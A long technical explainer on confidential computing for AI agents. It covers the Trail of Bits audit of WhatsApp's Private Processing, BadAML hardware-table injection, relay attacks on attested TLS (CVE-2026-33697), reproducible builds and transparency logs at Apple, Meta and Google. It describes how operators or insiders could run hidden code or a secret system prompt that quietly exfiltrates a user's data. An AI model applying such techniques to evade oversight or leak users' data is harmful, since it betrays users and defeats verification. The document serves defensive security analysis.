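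This limits what a client gains by requesting another report. Suppose an attacker takes over the agent at 9:30 through the bug in its invoice reader. A second report at 10:00 would contain the same measurement as the first, so it would not reveal the takeover. It could reveal only changes such as a restart with different code or a new firmware version. The service could issue tokens that expire after an hour, which would help if the attacker copied one and left, but it would keep renewing them if the attacker still controlled the agent.

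The standard for acceptance can change too. If AMD announces a serious firmware flaw, the service can raise its minimum patch level for later requests, but it cannot take back a token it has already sent. The user has to cancel that token with her mail provider.

### Inputs outside the measurement

Before a VM receives any mail, it boots using data from the host, including a description of its virtual hardware, a network address, certificates and other settings. Many of these vary from one machine to the next. If the measurement covered all of them, each machine could have a different measurement, and the list of accepted measurements would become unmanageable. Designers therefore leave some inputs out of the measurement. The operator can change those inputs without changing the measurement, so the software inside the VM has to treat them as hostile.

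In SEV-SNP, the hypervisor supplies the table that tells an operating system which features its processor has, and a false entry could lead the operating system to work insecurely. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the measurement does not include the table's contents, but the co-processor checks them at launch. The hypervisor can't avoid the check by using an ordinary page instead, because that would change the measurement.

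The hardware has no such check for most inputs, so their safety depends on the people who build the VM. There is good public evidence of how that can go wrong.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages from one user's phone to another's, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But features such as AI summaries need a larger model than a phone can run, so Meta offers Private Processing, a service that handles the messages in AMD confidential VMs with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* promises that sharing messages with the service does not make them available to Meta or anyone else.

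The client, the WhatsApp app on the phone, checks the report of one VM, the orchestrator, which in turn checks the VMs that run the models. Meta is the operator and also wrote much of the software inside the VMs.

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Six consultants spent a combined twelve weeks on the review in February 2025, with access to the source code and deployed machines. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta engineer with physical access to the servers. They found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards.

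They did find 28 issues, and rated eight as high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly before launch. It left the other eight unfixed, all low or informational, and gave a reason for each. In one of these, someone watching the network can still learn the length of the model's answer from the size of the encrypted message. Meta replied that exploiting this would take a sophisticated attack and reveal very little.

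Four of the eight high-severity issues involved an unchecked input or a missing check on evidence from the hardware (the environment variables, the hardware tables, the patch level and the GPU). The reports also contained no nonce from the client, and the client did not restrict which sections of a public software log it accepted. Meta fixed both of these issues but only partly fixed the last two. The client accepted any genuine AMD chip, even one that Meta did not own, and outsiders could not rebuild the VM's software to compare measurements.

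### Environment variables

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts. Meta's VMs took some of theirs from a disk of configuration files that the host supplied, and the measurement did not cover this disk. Certain variables make Linux load additional code into a program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a summary published in April 2026, explains that a malicious insider could have used such a variable to run their own code inside the VM and record every message, while the phone continued to receive a valid report with the expected measurement.

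Meta now allows only a fixed set of environment variables, whose values can be at most 50 characters long and contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. The disk is still outside the measurement, so the protection depends on this filter. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to stop passing outside data through environment variables in the long term.

### Hardware tables and BadAML

The second unmeasured input was a set of ACPI tables. ACPI is an industry standard that firmware uses to describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the tables. They contain small programs as well as data, and the operating system runs these programs with access to memory.

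On an ordinary server, this hardly matters, because the hypervisor can read the VM's memory anyway. In a confidential VM, the hypervisor can use the tables to get around the hardware's access checks, because the programs in them run inside the VM and the processor decrypts memory for them as it does for any other code there.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was a general problem. The attack, named after AML, the language of the programs in the tables, ran arbitrary code inside confidential VMs on both Linux and Windows without affecting attestation. Earlier attacks mostly depended on a flaw in one processor or operating system, but BadAML uses a feature that almost all processors and operating systems support.

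Meta fixed this by including the expected hash of the tables in the measurement. A new boot program, based on the open-source Project Oak, compares the hypervisor's tables with that hash. If the operator changes the tables, the comparison fails. Changing the expected hash to match would change the measurement.

Takekoshi and colleagues see a limit to this approach because somebody still has to audit the tables, and it is unclear who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, or how. This problem applies to Meta, which both produces the tables and runs the servers. The hash of each table is public, but it does not show what the table's program does. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta also publish the tables and the command that generates them.

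BadAML favors restricting which memory the programs can access. A confidential VM marks its private memory as encrypted and leaves unencrypted the areas it uses to communicate with devices. A program that describes hardware should need only the unencrypted areas, so the researchers changed the part of the operating system that runs these programs to deny them access to encrypted memory. The change took 396 lines of code on Linux, and 361 lines plus a five-byte patch to the existing software on Windows.

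They tested the change on 18 combinations of cloud provider, operating system and processor, covering Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It stopped the attack every time, and legitimate tables continued to work. Each memory access by a table's program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and occur mostly at boot. The change has a considerable advantage over measuring the tables, because nobody has to audit them, but every confidential VM needs an operating system that includes it. Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) proposed a similar patch for the Linux kernel in April 2026.

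Like Meta, Edgeless Systems overlooked the tables, even though it designed its product Contrast from the start on the assumption that an attacker might control the host. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a copy of a security advisory, reports the same weakness in Contrast.

### The patch level

Firmware on AMD's co-processor has had serious flaws, and AMD releases patches for them. A client needs to know the patch level because an attacker who controls old, flawed firmware may be able to make it sign false reports.

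The patch level appears both in the report, which the firmware writes, and in AMD's certificate for the signing key. WhatsApp's client enforced a minimum patch level but checked only the number in the report, so an attacker with compromised firmware could have reported the latest patch level.

The certificate is much harder to get around because firmware at a given patch level can derive the signing keys for that level and lower ones, but not for higher ones. Suppose the client requires level 8 and the compromised firmware is at level 5. The firmware can put an 8 in the report, but it can sign only with a key for level 5 or below. AMD's certificate for that key states the key's level, and the attacker cannot change the certificate without invalidating AMD's signature.

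Meta's client now also checks the four version numbers in the certificate against minimum values in the app's source code. All the information needed for this check was available to the client before the audit.

The phone relies on the VMs that run the models to check the attestation reports from their H100 GPUs, but the auditors found that the VMs were not checking them. The VMs now check the reports with Nvidia's tool before the main service starts. At the time of the final review, Meta had not yet added a check for certificates that Nvidia has revoked.

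A related, less severe issue was that the client did not use the policy field to require every protection the hardware offers. It already rejected VMs that allowed debugging, but it did not require, for example, that encrypted memory be hidden from the host. Meta replied that its version of the Linux kernel did not support the remaining settings and that it was working with vendors to add them. According to its documentation, Contrast does not require encrypted memory to be hidden either.

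### Implementation or model?

Trail of Bits concluded that the issues were gaps in implementation and deployment and "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model". It believes TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details. It adds that Meta would have found many of the problems by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or an input is malicious.

The repairs mostly support this. Meta dealt with the problems in the environment variables, the tables, the patch level and the GPU by changing software, while keeping the same AMD and Nvidia hardware. The patch-level error was clearly the client's, because it did not read the correct number that AMD had provided.

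The hardware tables are a harder case. *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2024), a talk on the same attack, argued that it raises a fundamental problem needing a long-term solution, because confidential VMs rely on firmware that an untrusted cloud provides. Operating systems were designed on the assumption that the underlying machine could be trusted. A confidential VM treats the host as untrusted but runs the same operating system, which still accepts what the host supplies in many places. Each of these places can be fixed, and in that sense the flaws are in the implementation. But Trail of Bits expects other deployments to repeat them, and a small company building an agent platform may not be able to afford twelve weeks of expert review.

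The audit did not cover AMD's or Nvidia's firmware, and the consultants did not attempt physical attacks or measure physical side channels. In their conclusion about the TEE model, they therefore assume that the hardware and its firmware work as the manufacturers describe.

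## Whether the client is connected to the attested machine

Suppose the operator owns two servers. Machine A has a sound TEE running the agent the user expects. Machine B is an ordinary server whose memory the operator can read. The user's client tries to connect to A, but the operator controls the data centre's network and routes the connection to B. The client sends a nonce and asks for an attestation report. B has no TEE, so it passes the nonce to A, receives A's report and sends it to the client.

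Every check on the report succeeds. The signatures lead to the chip maker, the nonce is the one the client just chose, and the measurement is on the accepted list. All of this is true of A, but if the client sends the mail token over the same connection, B can read it. Premise 3 is that the client is connected to the TEE the report describes, so the report has to contain something that ties that TEE to the connection.

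The key service described earlier avoids this problem by encrypting the token with a public key whose hash is in the report. This is enough for one small secret, but an agent exchanges mail, invoices and instructions with its user for hours, so it needs an ordinary two-way encrypted connection, which is harder to tie to a report.

### Replay, relay and diversion

Checking the nonce detects a replay, in which an attacker presents an old report, but not a relay, in which the attacker passes on a live report from another machine, as B did. The relayed report contains the correct nonce. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client programs, therefore lists protection against replay and relay as separate requirements.

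In a diversion, the client connects to a different machine from the one it meant to reach. That machine may have a genuine TEE and run the right code, so its report can be entirely true even if the machine is on the attacker's premises. A client that checks only the software can't tell it from the intended server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, trace the problem to unclear notions of identity in these protocols. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine on which physical attacks are feasible, and proposes proof of who owns the machine as the remedy.

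Press accounts tend to use "relay" and "diversion" interchangeably, but a protocol can prevent one and permit the other.

### Attested TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, opens each connection with a handshake. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, together with a random value. The server picks y and sends gʸ. Both can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who has seen only gˣ and gʸ can't.

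At this point the client shares a secret with somebody but doesn't know who. The server therefore sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake messages with the matching private key. Both sides then derive the application key from gˣʸ and a hash of the handshake messages. This key will encrypt the mail token and everything after it.

Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, sorts the designs by when attestation happens. A server can obtain its report before a client connects, but then the report can't contain the client's nonce. It can also obtain the report during the handshake and send it inside the certificate, or complete an ordinary handshake and attest afterwards.

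Attesting during the handshake lets the client check the report before it sends anything confidential. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina note in *TLS and TEEs* that the first application data could otherwise flow before attestation is complete. They work on Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computation that used the in-handshake method.

### From a missing nonce to CVE-2026-33697

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing and found attestation reports without a nonce to show they were fresh. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could save its report and TLS keys, then use them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Trail of Bits considered this worse than the break-in itself, because stolen session keys normally expose only one connection, since TLS uses new ones each time.

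Before launch, Meta added the client's random value from the TLS handshake to every report. This value changes with each connection, so it serves as the missing nonce. (Miladinovic and colleagues still list Meta's design as lacking freshness, but don't explain why this value wouldn't provide it.) The change addressed replay, but a live report with the right random value can still arrive over the wrong connection.

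Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet showed that this was a general weakness. They used ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical description of a protocol and searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated guarantee. Their model starts from a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion but still allowed relay. It covers connections in which only the server proves its identity.

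*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of binding between a report and a connection. Level 1 ties the report to the shared secret gˣʸ. Level 2 ties it to the client's handshake key, which also depends on the first message from each side. Level 3 ties it to the application key. Each level implies the ones below it. The paper reports results for seven existing or candidate bindings and one of its own. In the table, an early exporter is a value that TLS can derive at the start of the handshake.

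| What the report contains | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| The client's random value from TLS | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| A separate nonce for attestation | – | None |
| An early exporter | – | 1 |
| The server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a demonstration program of the Confidential Computing Consortium | None |
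| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier IETF draft | 1 |
| The researchers' own proposal | – | 2 |

All seven existing or candidate bindings allow relay, and the researchers doubt that any design can reach level 3 within the handshake without further assumptions. The application key depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one, including any report sent during the handshake. The server would therefore need the key to make the report, but it couldn't derive the key until the report existed.

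Miladinovic and colleagues at first planned to adopt the researchers' proposal, expecting level 2 to close the gap. In slides for an IETF meeting in July, Sardar (2026) argued that level 2 is not enough either.

The researchers first disclosed the weakness in October 2025. Cocos AI published a security advisory on 23 March 2026, rating the weakness 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Three days later, it entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5. Arawa's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of that record, lists no known exploitation as of 27 March.

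### The stolen key

To exploit the flaw in Cocos AI, an attacker must extract the private key that the TEE uses in the handshake. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists physical access, side channels and attacks on the processor's speculative execution as possible ways to get it. With the key, the attacker can complete a handshake in the TEE's place and pass on the TEE's genuine report. Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the client times out.

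Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding, but write that their protocol is secure if "the private key never leaves the TEE". *TEE Anchor* likewise calls designs robust if the attestation report includes data such as the server's certificate, and weak if it includes only a nonce. Sardar and colleagues count both kinds as insecure. The papers disagree on whether a protocol should remain secure even if an attacker steals a key that the hardware is supposed to protect.

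A client has good reason to check that it is connected to the attested machine. Although an attacker who can read a key out of a TEE can often read the mail token there too, the key may come from a machine the user didn't choose. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a vulnerability notice, describes an attacker who can intercept the client's traffic and has physical control of any single TEE machine. Secrets from that machine are enough to impersonate a Contrast service elsewhere, so choosing an operator with guarded buildings would give the user little protection against this attack.

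A better connection protocol only partly solves this. A level 3 binding stops the relay if the attacker has stolen a connection key, because the TEE puts only its own connections' values into its reports. But no binding works if the attacker has stolen the key that signs the reports, because the attacker can then write a report to match any connection. The Contrast notice accordingly attributes the problem to accepting a report "regardless of which machine produced it". The client would also need to know which machines to accept.

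The severity score of 7.5 accounts for the difficulty of the attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists local access and high complexity, along with high impact on confidentiality and integrity. Sardar and colleagues compare the score with those of several attacks on TEE hardware and firmware, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the flaw in Cocos AI can be exploited only after another attack has extracted a key, and the same table includes two hardware attacks with no score.

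### Affected products and later advisories

The official CVE record covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel hardware. The vulnerability had no patch at publication. Sardar and colleagues apply the same CVE to Meta's Private Processing and two software libraries from Privasys, and also list Contrast and the Consortium's demonstration program as vulnerable. Privasys acknowledged the problem in July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast on 29 July, and the Consortium archived its program. The researchers' timeline to the end of July contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

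By 5 September, Sardar and colleagues had counted 11 published records against in-handshake attestation, but there are fewer separate flaws than that. Three records describe the original Cocos AI flaw and come from the developer's advisory, the CVE catalogue and the European Union's database. Five are Privasys advisories for different packages, and one concerns Contrast. The other two, both published on 16 August, describe new flaws in Cocos AI, each rated critical at 9.1.

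The researchers also announced that more CVEs were coming. In early August, Sardar (2026) expected seven in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, an earlier version of the same draft. By September the number was 16, and the most severe had an estimated score of 9.8. These scores were preliminary, and some of the 16 may be CVE numbers for advisories the researchers had already counted.

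The Contrast notice appeared on 27 September with a severity of 7.4. On 9 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) described a flaw in Privasys's client software, which checked that a report matched the server's public key and the client's nonce but not the current TLS session. To exploit it, an attacker needs the enclave's TLS key, as with Cocos AI. Version 0.5.0 fixes the flaw by adding the session to the check. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) covers a related error in another Privasys product. CVE-2026-108269 scores 9.1, which is not directly comparable with the original 7.5 because it uses a newer version of the severity scale.

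### Is attestation itself broken?

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), published on 6 July, summarises a report by The Register. Other headlines made stronger claims. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, quotes claims that confidential computing's "core trust mechanism is broken" and that "the fix may not exist". He replies that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself still work. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software.

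He is right on the technical point. In a relay, the report accurately describes the TEE that produced it and the chip maker's signature is valid, so premise 2 can hold while premise 3 fails. The doubt about a fix concerns level 3 binding within the handshake, and the researchers themselves recommend attesting after the handshake.

That is limited reassurance for users of an affected product, because a client receives every report over some connection. The weakness appeared in independently built systems and in a proposed standard, and Trail of Bits' review of Private Processing missed it. Miladinovic and colleagues attribute the miss to the review's lack of formal methods. In its April 2026 summary, after the CVE was public, Trail of Bits recommended tying the report to a value derived from the handshake messages, as one of the post-handshake proposals does.

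Sardar and colleagues overstate the harm of in-handshake attestation when they write that it "does more damage than protection for AI agents". Without any attestation, the operator of the mail agent could run the agent on an ordinary server and read the token. With Cocos AI's in-handshake method, the operator must first extract a key from a TEE.

### Attesting after the handshake

In the post-handshake method, the client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake and then each derive an exporter, a value that depends on the secrets of that particular connection. The TEE includes this value in its report, and the client compares it with its own. If B sits between the client and A, there are two connections with two different exporters. A's report contains the exporter for its connection with B, which doesn't match the client's, so the client rejects the report.

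Sardar and colleagues believe that only this method can reach level 3. Usama and Tiru (2026), in slides on the leading post-handshake proposal, add that it leaves the handshake unchanged and relies on binding mechanisms that researchers have already formally verified. The attestation part still needed work. Usama and Sardar are the same person, so the main critic of in-handshake attestation also promotes the competing approach. However, the ProVerif models behind his findings are public, and several IETF participants have reproduced the results.

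The client must not send the mail token before the check succeeds, even though the connection is already open. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a software gate on the client's side that enforces this by holding back the end of the handshake and all application data until the client has verified the report. If verification fails, the gate drops the held data. Attestation runs alongside an unmodified handshake, and the report covers the origin of the server's half of the key exchange, gʸ. This design is not one of the seven bindings in the table.

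Van Lare proposes attesting each enclave before any connection exists, releasing a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. He argues that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret "because it could not attest". That holds for an ordinary server, but a genuine TEE in an attacker's workshop could attest. His scheme would stop diversion only if whoever releases the secret also checks which machine is requesting it.

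An IETF working group, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), is trying to agree on a standard. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. The group initially left in-handshake designs open. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, *SEAT*) record the supervising area director's advice to pick the best solution: "Nothing is excluded at this point".

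Progress was slow in the following months. At the March 2026 meeting, the IETF group's chairs listed the first version of the main in-handshake proposal as out of scope. They planned to judge all the proposals against an agreed set of use cases, but the group had not yet adopted the document describing them. Six participants thought the document was ready, none thought it wasn't, and 13 had no opinion. The IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* also records that only seven of the 26 people who answered had read the latest version of the in-handshake draft.

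That proposal, Sheffer's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), has since been revised further and has a post-handshake stage for repeating attestation during long sessions. Sardar and colleagues maintain that its in-handshake stage still permits relay, because the binding contains no secret that the two ends share. They accept that the post-handshake stage may prevent relay, but in that case they see no reason to keep the in-handshake stage. Ritz's *SEAT Architecture* (2026) instead supports attestation during the handshake, after it, or both.

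An older in-handshake draft was withdrawn in July. On 4 September, Privasys archived in-handshake attestation in two of its libraries and moved to the post-handshake method. At that point, the main SEAT proposals were still individual drafts that the working group had not adopted.

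## How a client can learn what the attested code does

Even with a genuine attestation report tied to its own connection, a client can't determine from the measurement alone whether the program files the user's invoices or forwards them to a stranger. Premise 4 is that the client can find out which the program does.

A client can learn what the attested code does only if someone publishes the source code and others can compile it and get the same measurement. A public log must also show that every client is offered the same releases, and competent people must read the source code of those releases. Hardly any users will do this work themselves. A user's client follows a rule, such as accepting only releases in a certain log, and the user relies on strangers to watch the log and report problems.

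### From source code to measurement

Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files. The tools may write the time of day or the name of a folder into the output, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. These differences change the measurement without affecting what the program does. To make a build reproducible, developers fix the version of every tool and library, replace timestamps with a constant and sort the files. Different people can then build the agent on different machines and get the same measurement.

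Published source code proves little without a reproducible build. A developer could publish a clean mail agent and deploy one with an extra line that copies each invoice. If outsiders can rebuild the agent from the published source, they will see that their measurement doesn't match the one in the attestation report. A tampered compiler could still put the same back door into everybody's copy, so the build tools need checking too.

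Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity issue (TOB-WAPI-18). Meta's VMs ran a custom version of Linux that combined public packages with Meta's own compiled programs. Engineers compiled the boot firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. Trail of Bits warned that changing one machine instruction could add a back door, and that a single engineer could add one that was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security staff.

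Meta responded with build provenance. An automated pipeline now compiles the software and keeps a record of which source went into each file, which Meta can check before deployment. A lone engineer who wanted to add a back door would have to put it in the source, where colleagues might notice it. But Meta runs the pipeline, so the record offers outsiders little protection from Meta. In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that full reproducibility "remains challenging".

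A company can also publish the compiled program itself, so researchers can examine exactly what runs without having to trust the build step. But compiled code lacks the comments and most of the names that make source code readable, so a review takes much longer and a well-hidden back door is easier to miss.

### When the operator writes the code

Attestation is most useful when the developer and the operator are different parties. If an independent developer writes the mail agent and a cloud company runs it, the cloud company cannot alter the agent without changing the measurement. The user still has to trust the developer, or someone who has read the code, but the developer does not control the servers.

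When the same company writes and runs the code, attestation proves only that the company is running the code it chose to run. Clients have to accept the company's updates to get security fixes. An update can therefore make a harmless program harmful, and the attestation report will still be valid.

Trail of Bits judged Meta's service by a standard it called "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. This standard is weaker than premise 4 because it relies on the company fearing exposure. It might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not an insider who expects to leave before anyone notices.

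### A special version for one user

Suppose the company that writes and runs the mail agent wants one user's invoices. It builds a version that sends a copy of each invoice to another server, and runs it for that user only.

If the user's client accepts any release with the company's signature, the company can sign the special version and route her connection to a machine running it. The attestation report is accurate and the signature is valid, so the client sends the mail password. Nobody else encounters the special version, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

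Now suppose clients accept only releases in a public transparency log. The company has to add the special version's measurement to the log before the user's client will send anything. People who watch the log see an entry that doesn't match any release they know, and they ask for the software. If the company publishes it, the people watching can find the code that copies invoices. If the company refuses, the unexplained entry stays in the log as evidence.

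The client can check that a release has a log entry, but not whether anybody has read the release. If someone later finds that the code leaks data, the company will already have any invoices the client sent. In the 2024 design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a cloud service for requests too demanding for an iPhone, Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. Clients could wait, say, two weeks before accepting a new release, but urgent security fixes would then arrive two weeks late.

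The company also has to send this user's request to a machine running the special version. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a defence called non-targetability. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer therefore can't pick out her request, and the company would have to run the special version for many other users to reach her. Meta and Google also use outside relays.

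This defence works less well for a mail agent, which learns whose mailbox it is handling when it logs in. The company could add a condition to the ordinary version so that it copies the invoices of one address and no others. Every client would see the same measurement and nothing in the log would look unusual, so only someone who read the code would find the condition.

### Keeping the log honest

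A log is useful only if everyone sees the same one. Cloudflare keeps the log for Meta's service as a series of numbered epochs, each signed and dated. At the time of the audit, epochs were not linked to the ones before them, so if Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show a researcher one measurement for epoch 500 and a user's phone another. The researcher and the user would have to compare their records epoch by epoch to notice.

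Trail of Bits recommended chaining the epochs:

D(n+1) = H(D(n) ‖ T(n+1))

Here D(n) is the log's digest at epoch n and T(n+1) is the next entry, with H and ‖ as in the launch measurement. A change to an old entry changes every later digest, so two people with the same latest digest have the same history. The auditors suggested a Merkle tree for the longer term, in which each hash covers the two below it. Proving that a release is among a million entries then takes about 20 hashes. Users and researchers still have to compare digests, since a dishonest log keeper could maintain two internally consistent trees.

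Meta replied that the attack would require two separate companies and that later versions would verify the log cryptographically. Its white paper, updated in October 2026, still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party" that is not based on a Merkle tree.

The client also has to look in the right log. WhatsApp's app used to accept sections that included unmonitored test logs, but Meta has since restricted which sections it accepts. Each type of software now has its own section.

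Append-only logs keep old releases with known flaws, so clients need a way to reject those releases. Meta's log entries expire after weeks for the VM's base image and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of revoked releases every three hours. Each list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest operator could withhold the newest list and keep using a revoked release for up to a day.

### Who reads the code

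Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Meta paid for a second review of Private Processing, in which NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on the design, the log proofs and other parts of the system. But a review covers only the version the consultants saw, and Meta releases a new base image every week.

Bounties give outsiders a reason to keep looking for flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026), from the security company Sentry, described a flaw in PCC, CVE-2026-20685, for which one of the company's researchers received $150,000. The award is good evidence that outsiders examine PCC and that Apple's own checks had missed a flaw.

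AI may make repeated review affordable. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used agents built on its Gemini 4 Carbon model to prove security guarantees of libsignal, the messaging app Signal's code library. If agents could produce such proofs for every weekly release, frequent updates would be less of a problem. Somebody would still have to choose the right properties to prove. For the mail agent, one might be that the program connects only to the user's mail and file services.

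### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In the 2024 design, Apple writes the software, runs the data centres and designs the processors. It publishes the compiled image of every production release, including boot firmware. It also publishes an environment for running a modified version on a Mac. A researcher can hash an image and compare the result with the log. Apple releases only part of the security-critical source, so outsiders can't rebuild the system from source and must study the compiled code instead.

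Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design "exceptional". The design's main weakness as an answer to premise 4 is that Apple also makes the hardware that takes the measurements. If that hardware reported a logged measurement while running something else, the log would not reveal it. Apple has commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions PCC servers, but the examination covers Apple's procedures, not what the code does.

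On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's cloud, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell. The older PCC servers stay in use, and InfoQ (2026) describes the change as an expansion, not a migration.

The new arrangement partly separates the software's author from its operator. Google runs the machines, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own. However, Google helped write the approved software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the serving platform as built jointly by the two companies.

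Apple includes everything from the firmware to the application in the trust base and promises to publish all the binaries (compiled programs). It requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so a stolen Intel signing key should not be enough to fake an approved machine. Users now depend on more companies, but a single company's failure may do less harm.

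The service started with only some of these protections. Apple said it would add the rest gradually during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide for later in 2026.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta, which both writes the code and operates the system, releases binaries only to "eligible researchers", while Apple releases them to the public. When a release contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced, Meta may hold the binaries back, typically for up to 90 days. With weekly releases, it could replace the base image a dozen times in that period.

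Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) but does not release the files, reasoning that they contain no code. That is reasonable for a feature that summarises messages, but a mail agent acts on its instructions. A secret prompt with an instruction to send invoices to a certain address would do as much harm as a back door. Contracted reviewers can see the private files under a confidentiality agreement, so for these files the user has to rely on people Meta has chosen.

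The auditors also found that the logged hash of a group of private files covered their contents and order but not their names. An engineer could rename files after the reviewers approved them, causing the service to use a file for a different purpose. Meta left this low-severity issue open, citing its access controls and its checks that private files cannot run as code.

### Google's Private AI Compute

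Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for phones, which runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips. Google publishes a hash of each application binary before it handles any traffic, and shows binaries and source to the auditors it hires. An outsider can see that a new version exists but not what it does. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence.

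*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit for NCC Group by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), explains that the phone relies on Google to check much of the evidence. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

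This stops a rogue administrator, who would have to get past several teams' controls, but not Google, which could have Borg Prime issue a token to altered software. Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data is well protected from insiders and outsiders unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides to extract it. They consider this exception unavoidable, since whoever builds the chips can always add a way to get the data out.

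They are right about the hardware, but that doesn't justify keeping the software private. Apple also designs its own chips for PCC, and it publishes its binaries. If Google did the same, it could still change the software, but a change would be much harder to hide.

A client cannot learn what code does from its hash alone, as a planned Google update shows. In 2025, Google promised to discard a user's data at the end of each session. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across devices, which Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports as a plan. The memory may be well protected, but a user who cares about the earlier promise could not tell from the published hashes which release starts keeping her data.

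### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere writes the serving software for Model Vault, its service for companies. Intel's start-up check on the values Cohere registers is an independent check on the machine, but Intel does not vouch for what the software does. Cohere plans to open its serving code, which would let customers read it, but they would also need a reproducible build to confirm that the server was running the code they had read.

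| Service | Who writes the code | Who runs it | What is published | What outsiders can rebuild | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, 2024 | Apple | Apple | Log, all production binaries, some source | Not the full system | Apple, including as chip designer |
| Apple PCC in Google's cloud, 2026 | Apple, with Google on the platform | Google | All binaries promised | No full rebuild promised | Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia |
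| Meta Private Processing | Meta | Meta | Log, binaries for eligible researchers | Not the full VM image | Meta, Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Hashes of application binaries | Only open-source parts, such as the connection library | Google, including as chip designer, and AMD |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere | Cohere | Serving code planned | Nothing yet | Cohere and the chip makers |

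### Firmware supplied by the cloud

A small company that publishes its mail agent's source, makes the build reproducible and logs every release may still not know everything that runs in its confidential VM, because on the large public clouds the provider normally supplies the lowest layer of software inside the VM. That layer starts before the customer's operating system and can interfere with everything above it.

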